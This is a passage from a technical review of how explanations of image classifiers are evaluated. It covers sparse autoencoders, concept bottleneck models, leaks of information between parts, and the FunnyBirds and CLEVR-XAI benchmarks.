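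IoU was much higher for the weakest responses, at about 0.21 to 0.22 on ADE20K with all three kinds of mask. But explanations in this range were often uninformative defaults, such as "building" or "person", that the search falls back on when nothing fits. IoU scores from different response ranges therefore can't be compared.

The best evidence for the open vocabulary comes from 100 people who rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For the bird network, they gave the open vocabulary's concepts 4.30 for relevance to the task, compared with 2.59 for the fixed vocabulary and 1.51 for human masks from ADE20K. But the fixed vocabulary scored highest on whether the concepts appeared in the highlighted areas, with 3.83 compared with 3.32 for the open vocabulary. The fixed vocabulary's label was often "bird", which is true of every bird photograph and so doesn't help tell species apart.

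Users can also add missing words after looking at a unit. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows, which ADE20K doesn't label, and its IoU rose when La Rosa and Gilpin added suitable words. They argue that adding words is safe because the search ignores those that don't fit. But adding words after looking at a unit is a form of tuning, so the final score should come from new images.

### Sparse autoencoders

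Researchers now often study features learned by a sparse autoencoder instead of a network's own units. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's output from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature is a direction in the layer. Unlike Net2Vec, the autoencoder learns these directions without labels, so the labels can be kept for testing.

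In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on DINOv3, a large image model trained without labels. They divided ADE20K images into patches and found the feature that best predicted where each class appeared. They compared the autoencoders with three older ways of decomposing a layer: k-means, which groups similar patches, and PCA and SemiNMF, which find a smaller set of directions.

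| Method | Mean average precision | Classes found (%) | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6 | 0.795 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9 | 0.612 |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9 | 0.696 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4 | 0.748 |
| Best autoencoder variant | 0.389 | 57.6 | 0.788 |

Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds, and a class counts as found if its best feature has an average precision of at least 0.3. Purity is the share of a feature's 16 strongest patches that are correct. Like the purity score for prototypes, it ignores weaker matches. K-means would rank first on purity alone, although it found almost none of the classes.

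The autoencoder also had many more features than PCA, which used 256, so it had more chances to match each class. That can't explain its advantage over k-means, which had as many clusters as the autoencoder had features.

Beattie and colleagues trained the features without ADE20K labels but used its training masks to choose the layer and the autoencoder. They reported results on separate images, but a team without masks couldn't choose this way. The choice of autoencoder can matter a great deal, since one trained on another image model, Perception Encoder, found only 9.2% of the classes.

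They also show how to score features with weaker labels. For three pairs of butterfly subspecies that mimic each other, they used only the subspecies names to rank features by how well each one separated the pair. An expert then examined the top five features for each pair. Depending on the pair, 60% to 100% of them matched traits that biologists already use to tell the butterflies apart. The test covered only 15 features and relied on one expert, who was also a co-author, but checking the features took far less work than drawing masks on thousands of photographs.

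Class labels also allow a larger but coarser test. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses 50 training images per class to select the most informative features, then measures how well those features identify the class in new images. It covers six datasets, including ImageNet and the texture labels that Broden also uses. The test can show that a feature responds to photographs of a class, but not whether the feature responds to the object or the background.

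#### Matching features to bird attributes

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches features to the 312 attributes of CUB-200-2011. The features describe whole images, so the paper compares the images that activate a feature with those that have an attribute.

One attribute may be split among several features. Suppose 100 images show a striped belly, and a feature is active on 60 of them and on ten other images. Its F1 score is 2 × 60/(70 + 100), or 0.71. The program then searches for a feature that covers the remaining 40 images. If the second feature adds 30 of them and five images without a striped belly, the pair scores 2 × 90/(105 + 100), or 0.88. The program stops when another feature no longer improves the score or, in the main experiments, once it has three features.

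Larger dictionaries match more attributes by chance, even if the autoencoder is untrained. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. Subtracting this baseline would improve any of the comparisons with labels.

Klotz and colleagues also tested older metrics on untrained autoencoders. One was the monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which uses an image model to measure how similar a feature's activating images are and needs no human labels. The average score hardly changed when they replaced the trained autoencoder with an untrained one or with random numbers. The score was meant for single features, so this result is mainly a reason not to judge a whole autoencoder by its average score.

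A matched feature may still respond to something that merely accompanies the attribute, such as water behind birds with webbed feet. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird photographs that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or striped belly. They record whether the features matched to the new attribute switch on and whether those matched to the old one switch off:

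score = Δ<sub>add</sub> − Δ<sub>rem</sub>

Here Δ<sub>add</sub> is the average change for the added attribute and Δ<sub>rem</sub> is the average change for the removed one. If the "striped" features switch on in 40% of pairs and the "solid" features switch off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3), or 0.7. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero.

The two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. With TopK, a common type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the bird attributes better up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited images peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A team that relied on matching alone would have chosen a dictionary whose features responded less reliably to the attributes they were named after.

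In a blind check, reviewers rejected 10.7% of the edited image pairs that had passed the automatic filter, so some features may have received the wrong score because the generator changed the wrong thing. The test also covers only 43 attributes, all from CUB's list, so a feature for a Song Sparrow's moustache stripe would still have no attribute to match.

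## Scoring models that predict attributes

An ordinary network learns its internal features without names, so researchers have to match them to attributes afterwards. A concept bottleneck model learns the names from the start. The version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* has two stages. A network *g* turns a bird photograph *x* into 112 scores, one for each attribute, such as "black wing", and a simpler model *f* predicts the species from those scores alone:

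predicted species = *f*(*g*(*x*))

For birds, *f* is a single linear layer, so it computes each species' score as a weighted sum of the attribute scores. Designers can train the two stages independently, with *f* learning from the attribute labels, or in sequence, with *f* learning from *g*'s predictions. They can also train both jointly, which lets the species labels influence the attribute scores.

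| Training | Species error (%) | Attribute error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5 | 9.3 (linear model fitted afterwards) |

The joint model is almost as accurate as the ordinary network, and a user can correct the attributes it predicts. If it scores a brown wing as black, the user can change the scores, and *f* recomputes the species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the general form of this procedure, in which the user replaces any subset of the predicted attributes with true values and keeps the rest.

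The 2020 experiments used the dataset's labels in place of a user. Each correction covered a group of related attributes, since a person would name the wing's colour rather than answer yes or no for each option. Parts that weren't visible were skipped. Species accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups were corrected. The gain was largest with independent training, where *f* had learned from the same kind of values that the corrections supply.

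These models train on the attribute labels, so low attribute error mainly shows that the training worked. How useful that result is depends on what the labels record.

### What the majority vote hides

*Concept Bottleneck Models* introduced the majority vote that many teams use to clean noisy attribute labels. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets it. The procedure then drops attributes that too few species still have, which cuts the list from 312 to 112.

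Suppose 42 of a species' 60 photographs show a red crown, and the other 18 show young birds with a brown one. After the vote, all 60 photographs have the label "red crown" and none has "brown crown". For each attribute, a model that describes every crown correctly matches the labels on 42 of the 60 photographs, or 70%, while a model that ignores the crown, identifies the species and predicts its usual attributes matches them on all 60.

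On the real data, the workers' labels match the voted ones only about 82% of the time, yet published models score around 95–97% against the voted labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* argues that a model can score so far above 82% only by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. In roughly 65% of the conflicts, the worker recorded an attribute that the vote removed, like the brown crowns. In the rest, the vote added an attribute that the worker hadn't recorded, like the young bird's red crown.

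The vote also makes the simulated corrections look more effective than they would be in practice. Every species has its own list of voted attributes, so a user who supplies enough of them has nearly identified the species.

### Why attribute accuracy is not enough

The joint model could have reached its 97% attribute accuracy just by recognising species and recalling their attributes. It identifies the right species in about 80% of photographs. Suppose it only recalled the voted attributes of whichever species it chose, and that a wrongly chosen species shared 85% of its attributes with the right one. Its attribute accuracy would then be roughly 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85, or 97%. We can't tell from its attribute accuracy whether it works this way.

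Better labels wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the attributes of birds' parts are correlated. If nearly all birds with glossy black wings also have black bills, a model can predict "black bill" from the wing. It will then be wrong about the unusual bird with glossy black wings and a yellow bill, when a user most needs the prediction to describe the bill.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a bound on how well such a shortcut can do. Suppose the model already knows some other attributes perfectly. There are *s* conditions on those attributes, each of which holds in at least a share *β* of images and, when it holds, predicts the bill with an error of at most *α*. Then some predictor that never uses the bill has

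error ≤ *α* + (1 − *β*)<sup>*s*</sup>

With five conditions that each hold in half the photographs and predict the bill with 95% accuracy, the bound is 0.05 + 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 8%. If the conditions are independent, the second term is the chance that none of them holds. Attributes of real birds aren't independent, so a shortcut may need more conditions.

Concept bottleneck models also predict species more accurately than the attributes seem to allow. The audit trained classifiers on the workers' attribute labels for each photograph, without the image, and the best one was right 37.5% of the time. Concept bottleneck models reach 70–80%. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because the labels are noisy and a score such as 0.7 for "black wing" can reflect real visual detail that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But the gap is large enough to question whether the models rely only on the attributes.

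Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had a joint model predict the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays using only one clinical attribute at a time. Its typical error was 0.44 to 0.50 grades, depending on the attribute. A model that received the attribute's true value did worse, with errors of 0.59 to 0.80, so the joint model's attribute score must have carried other information about severity.

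### Finding where an attribute prediction comes from

Margeloiu and colleagues also computed heat maps for individual bird attributes on training images and judged them by eye. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs, whether the model's stages were trained jointly or independently. They suggested that existing heat-map methods may not suit these models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) scored such maps against the part points and reached the same conclusion. It also found that attributes with similar predicted values tended to have similar maps.

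Covering part of the photograph tests a model without depending on a heat-map method. Raman and colleagues call a model local if its prediction for an attribute depends only on the region that shows the attribute. On CUB-200-2011, they blacked out the area around a part's point, up to 30% of the image's width away, except for pixels closer to another part. They then measured how much the predicted probability of an attribute changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. A local model's prediction for "tail colour" should change a lot when the tail is covered and hardly at all when the head is covered.

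| Model | Species accuracy (%) | Change when the right part is covered | Change when another part is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 67.1 | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Concept embedding model | 68.1 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Probabilistic version | 68.2 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Label-free version | 74.6 | 0.053 | 0.052 |

A concept embedding model represents each attribute by a vector instead of a single number, and the probabilistic version adds a measure of uncertainty. The label-free version needs no attribute labels. In these three models and the basic one, covering the tail affected "tail colour" about as much as covering an unrelated part did. Raman and colleagues consider the embedding and probabilistic models promising, but the small changes on birds show only that these models' predictions barely respond to covering either part. The basic model did somewhat better on photographs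 of everyday objects, where predictions changed by 0.144 when the relevant part was covered and 0.095 when an unrelated part was.

Training on the voted labels encourages this behaviour. A bird whose tail is behind a branch is still labelled with its species' tail colour, so the model has to learn to predict the colour from something else.

A model can also depend on irrelevant pixels when the labels are uncorrelated and those pixels don't help it predict the labels. Raman and colleagues showed this with simple images in which each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently. A seven-layer model identified every shape, yet carefully chosen changes elsewhere in the image could completely reverse its answers. These changes are far more extreme than anything in a normal photograph.

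#### Forcing the model to use small patches

The audit used a network whose features each depend on a patch of only 33 × 33 pixels, so the location of an attribute's highest score also shows where the evidence came from. The audit counted a location as correct if its distance from the point marking the correct part was at most 15% of the bounding box's diagonal.

With voted labels, 80% of the locations for head attributes were correct, but only 18% of those for body attributes. The model predicted body, wing and tail attributes mostly from patches on the head, which is the best place to recognise a species. When the same network learned from the labels of individual photographs, 59% of the head locations and 46% of the body locations were correct. It still did poorly on tails (8%) and legs (4%). Small patches limit how much of the bird the model can use for one attribute, but the training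 labels determine which patch it uses.

The small patches reduced attribute accuracy from 95.8% to 90.4%. The share of species that a linear model could identify from the attribute scores also fell from 72% to 43%, which is close to what the workers' labels support. This suggests that much of the higher accuracy had come from features that combine evidence across the bird, although changing the network may have had other effects.

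The audit then tested a concept embedding model by blurring parts of the bird in photographs. Blurring the part that an attribute describes lowered the attribute's score by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. This is partly because the model's species prediction doesn't depend only on the visible scores. The model was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% for a linear model that received only those scores. A user who inspects or corrects the scores therefore sees only some of the evidence behind the prediction.

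### Changing one attribute at a time

Covering a part removes information without creating a new correct answer. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) instead uses images in which a familiar species has one unfamiliar attribute, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. A model that uses the visible crown should predict yellow, while one that relies on the Blue Jay's usual attributes will predict blue.

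Image generators tend to draw an ordinary Blue Jay in response to such requests. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images together from the same random noise, one of the Blue Jay and one of a bird on which the new attribute is easier to draw. In the early steps, the program averaged the two images' updates wherever they were similar. It then linked the updates less closely so that the images could become different birds, and discarded the second image.

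The researchers chose 33 species that the generator drew reliably and made 500 images for each combination of species and attribute. They used a model that answers questions about images to check for the new attribute, and kept the 50 most convincing images per combination. People then checked samples and removed unreliable combinations. The final set has 38,400 images, covering 768 combinations and 32 new attributes. Volunteers identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time, so the images are probably clear enough for a fair test.

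The table gives results for models trained on voted labels, using the 17 new attributes that are also on the list of 112. The last column is the average of the two before it.

| Model | Attribute accuracy on CUB (%) | Reports the new attribute (%) | Correctly omits the old one (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 96.7 | 40.8 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| Joint | 96.9 | 34.3 | 54.0 | 44.2 |
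| Separate network per attribute | 79.4 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 50.2 |
| Concept embedding model | 81.3 | 45.7 | 87.2 | 66.5 |
| People | 82.5 | 94.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model reported the new attribute less often than a coin flip would. That comparison is a little harsh, because most attributes are absent from most birds, and a model that leans towards "absent" will score below 50% on this measure. The average is more informative, since a coin flip and a model that always answers "absent" both score 50% on it.

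The two models with nearly perfect accuracy on CUB did worse than that. About half the time, they reported the old attribute when it was no longer there, as a model that recalls species would. The separate networks almost never reported either attribute, yet scored 79.4% on CUB. A benchmark should report what a model that answers "absent" every time would score.

Only the concept embedding model was clearly above 50%. It may not be typical of concept embedding models, because its accuracy on CUB was 81.3%, compared with 94.9% for the one in the audit. Training on labels for individual photographs didn't solve the problem either. The best basic model trained that way averaged 53.2%, perhaps because real birds rarely have one attribute without the others that usually appear with it.

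### What the features of one part reveal about the others

All these tests examine finished attribute predictions. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) examines the image features that such models use to make their predictions. Many interpretable models select the features at the bill, for example, and treat them as a description of the bill. But in a large modern network, every layer mixes information between each location and the rest of the image, so the features at the bill can represent the whole bird. The paper's title refers to this as metonymy, a figure of speech in which one thing stands for another related to it.

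The test began with masks that an existing program had produced by dividing each bird or face into parts. Aniraj and colleagues then extracted features for each part in two ways:

- **Late masking:** the network processes the whole image, and the program averages the features inside the part's mask. This is how most part-based models work.
- **Early masking:** the program blocks the exchange of information between parts at every layer, so a part's features depend only on its own pixels.

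The networks stayed fixed. For each part, Aniraj and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to predict the attributes of all parts from that part's features. They measured its success by mean average precision and defined the specificity of part *g* as

PS<sub>g</sub> = (precision on *g*'s attributes from *g*'s own features) − (precision on *g*'s attributes from other parts' features)

If head features predict head attributes with a precision of 0.60 and wing features predict them with a precision of 0.58, the specificity of the head is 0.02, so the wing features are almost as informative about the head as the head features are. A network's score is the average specificity over parts.

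Low specificity alone doesn't prove a leak, because a wing's colour can be a good clue to the colour of the head. Early masking provides a comparison, because it keeps the natural correlation between the parts' colours but prevents the network from copying information from one part to another.

| Network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
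| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
| SAM | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

The birds are from CUB-200-2011 and the faces from CelebA. Early masking gave higher specificity in every network where Aniraj and colleagues could make the comparison. On faces, specificity was 4 to 15 times as high with early masking, so without it the features at the mouth, for example, must contain much about the rest of the face. SelfPatch, whose training encourages local features, and SAM, which learned to outline objects, did better on faces than most of the other networks but still scored far below early masking.

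The ratio was smaller on birds, from 1.2 to 3.7. Even with early masking, specificity was at most 0.07, probably because the attributes of a bird's parts are strongly correlated. CUB-200-2011 is therefore a poor dataset for detecting this kind of leak, although it is the standard one for attribute models. Faces work better because whether a person is wearing a hat gives little indication of whether they are smiling.

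The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Early masking gives the network isolated fragments, unlike the images it learned from, and the program takes their features from a summary vector instead of averaging over locations. These changes could account for some of the difference, but are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap on faces.

#### The two-stage remedy

Aniraj and colleagues then built early masking into a model. Its first stage divides the object into parts, and its second processes each part separately and predicts the attributes. Masks whose values are all 0 or 1 prevent leaks, but they make it hard to train the first stage using the second stage's errors. The most successful version used these masks to compute predictions and soft masks, with values between 0 and 1, to compute the training updates.

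Using two stages instead of one raised specificity from 0.035 to 0.056 on birds and from 0.017 to 0.167 on faces. It also improved the match between the discovered parts and the labelled part points from 50.3 to 73.9 on birds and from 49.5 to 97.5 on faces, where 100 is perfect agreement. However, it needs about twice as much computation.

Aniraj and colleagues also tested their models on chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined disease. They checked how often the part that most strongly predicted a disease overlapped with the outline. The share rose from 0.58 with the one-stage model to 0.76 with the two-stage model. But a single shared pixel counted as overlap, and the two-stage model tends to produce larger parts, which overlap with more outlines by chance. Comparing the models at equal part size would show how much of the gain comes from larger parts.

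### What this means for scores based on location

The leak affects any score that assumes a model uses a part because it takes features from that part's location. The score may be right that the features came from the bill's location, but those features may describe the wing. A part-prototype network could have perfect consistency on the bill and still make the same decision if the bill were a different colour.

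This also applies to precision, recall and IoU when the map comes from a deep layer and is enlarged to the size of the photograph. These scores can still expose a failure, since a map that misses the bill entirely is a bad sign for a "black bill" prediction. To support the claim that the model used the bill, an evaluator has to restrict which pixels can affect the features, or change the bill and check whether the prediction changes accordingly.

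### Models that never trained on the attribute labels

Some newer models get their concepts from a vision-language model such as CLIP. They compare a photograph with phrases like "black bill" and use the similarity as the attribute's score. They need no attribute labels for training, so a high score can't come from memorising the voted labels of each species. However, the vision-language model may have learned from captions what the species usually look like.

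Bader and colleagues tested six vision-language models by asking each to choose one option from a group, such as crown colours, or "none". On the altered birds, the models chose the new attribute 39.2–46.8% of the time, against 9.3% for random guessing and 92.4% for people, so the models clearly respond to the altered part to some extent. The trained models had similar figures on an easier task, in which they only had to answer yes or no.

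They also chose the species' old attribute 18–27% of the time, two to three times as often as expected from random guessing. Training on vast numbers of captioned images evidently doesn't stop a model from reporting what a Blue Jay normally looks like.

On ordinary CUB images, all six models scored between 79.1% and 80.1%, so the standard labels hardly separate them. Random guessing would score 74.6%. The workers' own labels scored only 65.3% against the voted ones, which is worse than guessing, so this benchmark is a weak basis for ranking models.

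The masking tests give little reason to expect label-free models to use parts better. In Raman and colleagues' experiment, the label-free model had the highest species accuracy of the four, but covering the right part changed its attribute scores hardly more than covering another part. According to the audit, Jeon and colleagues found in 2025 that label-free models' scores kept 87–90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted. CLIP's own features leaked between parts in Aniraj and colleagues' test, so a model built on them can have the same problem without training on any bird attributes.

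## Testing whether a high score reflects what the model uses

Suppose a network sorts photographs into gulls, sparrows and woodpeckers. Nearly all the gull photographs show water, and the network has learned to predict "gull" when it detects water. For one photograph of a gull, it gives "gull" a probability of 0.95. If we replace the bird with more water, the probability falls only to 0.90. If we keep the bird and replace the water with grass, it falls to 0.15.

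We can compare two maps for this photograph. One highlights the water, and the other comes from an edge detector that has no access to the network and fills in the largest outline it finds.

| Map | IoU with the bird's mask | Fall in "gull" probability when its region is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0 | 0.80 |
| Outline of the bird | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The label score ranks the correct explanation last. If someone retrained the network to recognise gulls by their bills, the edge detector would produce the same outline and get the same 0.90, so its score carries no information about the network. The main objection to scoring explanations with human labels is that a map can match the labels perfectly without any connection to the model.

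Some real classifiers rely on backgrounds. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, cite classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and others that detect a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. They add that IoU gives higher scores to maps that cover a whole object, although a classifier may need only part of it.

### What fine-grained classes rule out

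The objection is weaker if the network has to separate two species of gull, because both appear near water and so water no longer helps. Suppose the species differ only in the bill and the eye, their backgrounds are alike, and the network names the right one in 90% of photographs. Guessing would give 50%, so the network must be using the bill, the eye or both in many of the photographs. A map that highlights the water is then probably wrong. A map that highlights the whole bird also scores badly. If 12 parts are visible, only the bill and the eye count as correct, so its precision is 2/12, or 0.17.

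This is a good defence of benchmarks built on similar species, but it holds only under several conditions. One is that the species differ in few parts. In the ground truth that Wang and Vasconcelos derive for birds, an average pair of species differs in 12 of 15 parts. A network could separate such a pair by the legs alone, and a map that highlights the bill would still count as correct. The defence therefore shows that the network uses some of the listed parts, but not that it uses the ones the map highlights.

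It also concerns the network's accuracy over many photographs. In any single photograph, the network may have reached the right answer by luck or from the background. A map that highlights the bill may reflect features that describe the wing, because information spreads between parts inside the network.

The condition most likely to fail is that the backgrounds are alike. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with three types of tumour. Earlier research had predicted the type from information other than the tumour itself, such as the anatomy visible in the slice chosen for the dataset.

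Akter and colleagues' ordinary network correctly identified 94.9% of pituitary tumours, but the peak of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 7.1% of those scans. The network may still have used the tumour, since the maps may be too coarse to show it. But high accuracy on closely related classes isn't enough to assume that it did. A team can test the assumption by erasing the labelled object from every image and training a classifier on what remains. If that classifier does much better than chance, the background contains usable clues.

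### Birds with removable parts

Part labels on a photograph show where the beak is, but not how much the network relies on it. Computer-generated images can provide both, because a program can redraw the same scene without the beak. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset for this purpose, with 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented species.

Each bird has one of four beaks, three kinds of eyes, four kinds of feet, nine tails and six pairs of wings. The 50 species are a random sample of the 2,592 possible combinations. The program varies the viewpoint and lighting and adds random objects to the background. A person who had learned the species identified 97.4% of the test images, so the task is solvable.

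To measure a part's importance, the program removes it and records how far the network's score for the correct species falls. If removing the beak lowers the score by 4 points and removing the feet lowers it by 1, the beak matters more.

A network trained only on complete birds might behave unpredictably when shown a bird without a beak. To avoid this, Hesse and colleagues also train on incomplete birds. In half of the training images, they remove a random number of parts, from none to all five. Every species that has all the remaining parts counts as a correct answer. For example, if three species differ only in their beaks, all three are correct answers for an image with the beak removed.

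This makes the removal test much cleaner than covering part of a photograph with grey pixels. It probably also changes the network, because training on incomplete birds makes it more likely to learn every part. A network trained only on complete birds might identify most species from the tail and wings. The results therefore apply to networks trained this way, and the same explanation method could do better or worse on others.

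Removing one part at a time can also miss parts that give the network the same information. Suppose a species has both a unique beak and a unique tail. If the network needs only one of them to identify the species, removing either one may barely change its score, while removing both would change it more. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the network processes each part separately, which real networks may not do.

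#### Putting different explanations on one scale

Hesse and colleagues convert explanations into an importance score for each part and a list of important parts. For a heat map, they add up the values inside the part's mask, which they first widen slightly to include its edges. A part goes on the list if it holds more than a set percentage of the map's total. LIME marks regions as important or not but gives no importance scores, so a part goes on the list if LIME marks enough of its pixels. For a part-prototype network, they multiply each prototype's similarity by its weight for the species and assign the result to the box around the match.

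The correctness score compares the importances with the measured falls. It uses Spearman's rank correlation *ρ*, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

correctness = 1/2 + *ρ*/2, averaged over the test images

Here is an invented example:

| Part | Fall in score when removed | Importance in the heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4.0 | 30 |
| Wings | 3.0 | 40 |
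| Tail | 2.0 | 15 |
| Feet | 1.0 | 5 |
| Eyes | 0.2 | 10 |

The map's ranking swaps the beak with the wings and the feet with the eyes. The rank correlation is 0.8, so the correctness is 0.9. A map that ranks the parts at random would have an average correctness of 0.5.

Four other checks use the list of important parts. One compares it with the sets of parts known to be enough to identify the species. The preservation check removes every part that isn't on the list and tests whether the prediction stays the same. The deletion check removes the listed parts and tests whether the prediction changes. Distractibility penalises a list for including parts or background objects whose removal makes almost no difference, because otherwise a list of everything would do very well.

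Contrastivity tests whether the explanation changes with the species it is meant to explain. The program picks two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the image, and the two pairs don't overlap. For example, one species might share the bird's beak and tail, and the other its wings and feet. The explanation for each species should then put more weight on the parts that species shares with the bird.

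#### What the 24 combinations showed

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table shows four methods on three networks, and each cell lists correctness, then contrastivity. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of network than the other two.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.92 | 0.59 / 0.98 | 0.65 / 0.91 |
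| Grad-CAM | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Input × gradient | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.80 | 0.51 / 0.67 |

The methods were better at finding important parts than at ranking them. The highest of the 24 correctness scores was 0.79, for RISE on the transformer, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. Grad-CAM scored 0.55 on ResNet-50, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.10, so its ranking of the parts was little better than random.

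A method's score can also depend on the network. On VGG16, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients had similar averages of completeness, correctness and contrastivity, at 0.86 and 0.85. On the transformer, Grad-CAM averaged 0.66 and integrated gradients 0.82. When Hesse and colleagues trained three of the networks a second time, this average changed by at most 0.04 for the two methods they checked, so Grad-CAM's drop of 0.20 is unlikely to be noise.

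BagNet had the highest average overall, at 0.90. It classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, which suits both heat maps and tests that remove one part at a time.

The published scores can also be used to test the defence of labels. The score that compares the listed parts with those known to identify the species requires only labels, while the preservation check measures the network's response. These two scores have a correlation of 0.99 across 20 of the combinations, excluding LIME, which has no correctness score, and ProtoPNet, whose scores contained an error. The correlation between the label-based score and correctness is only about 0.28.

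The 0.99 partly results from how the checks are designed, because a list of all five parts gets a perfect score on both. Even so, the comparison suggests that labels can be a good guide to whether an explanation includes enough parts when the background is irrelevant. They don't reliably show whether it ranks the parts correctly.

A method's correctness score can depend heavily on how its explanations are converted to part importances, as the ProtoPNet error shows. Hesse and colleagues reported a correctness of 0.24, which is a rank correlation of about −0.52 and clearly worse than a random ranking. In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) found a mistake in the released code. Correcting it raised the score to 0.75, and replacing the boxes with the network's more detailed similarity maps raised it to 0.83. These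 changes moved ProtoPNet from the worst correctness among the methods with importances to one of the best, with no change to the network.

Researchers still use the dataset. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) applies it to the three released networks and lists the important parts using thresholds from 1% to 50% of a map's total. *ConEx* (2026) reports both FunnyBirds scores and overlap with object masks in photographs. This combination is sensible because neither kind of image is sufficient alone.

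### Questions about coloured shapes

CLEVR-XAI, a dataset from Arras and colleagues, uses questions to control which parts of an image are relevant. Each of its 10,000 images shows three to ten coloured shapes on a plain grey surface, and a network has to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The sphere is the ground truth for this question, but another question about the same image has a different object as its ground truth. A map that outlines everything or always highlights the centre therefore scores badly.

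There are 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 harder ones that involve counting or comparing objects. For the simple questions, Arras and colleagues mainly measure mass accuracy, the share of a map's heat that falls on the correct object, and rank accuracy. If the object has 200 pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the map's 200 highest-scoring pixels that lie on it. Neither score requires the heat to cover the whole object.

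The ground truth is still valid only if the network uses the object in the question. Arras and colleagues tested this assumption with questions about colour, because only the object itself shows its colour. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02 on these questions, which suggests that the assumption was reasonable for the other simple questions too.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction score back through the network layer by layer. It had the best mass accuracy on simple questions, at 0.85, compared with 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.49 for plain gradients. Grad-CAM was one of the two worst methods, although it had been among the best on FunnyBirds with VGG16.

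The architecture probably explains some of this reversal. In the CLEVR-XAI network, the question enters only after the layer Grad-CAM takes its maps from. Grad-CAM can weight those maps differently for each question, but it averages away the information about which location the question made important.

Arras and colleagues also chose each method's settings on the benchmark, so the scores show what the methods can achieve with good tuning. Integrated gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.71 when the starting image was a uniform image in the dataset's average colour, but 0.27 when it was the usual black one. Without a ground truth, users would not know which starting image to choose.

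### Cheap checks on photographs

Synthetic images can't show whether a method works on real birds, but some simple checks can expose a bad method there.

#### Randomise the weights

If a method explains what a network has learned, its maps should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. An edge detector would fail this test because its output depends only on the photograph. The test requires no labels or new training.

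Wang and Vasconcelos tried five heat-map methods on birds, and all five passed this test, Score-CAM most clearly. They also shifted each photograph by 1 to 10 pixels and compared the highlighted regions before and after. The average IoU was almost always above 75%, so small shifts rarely changed the explanation much.

These checks are useful for rejecting methods, but passing them is only weak evidence that a method is faithful. A map can change completely when the weights change and still highlight a part that the trained network doesn't use. The shift test is even easier to pass, because a blob fixed at the centre of the picture would pass it.

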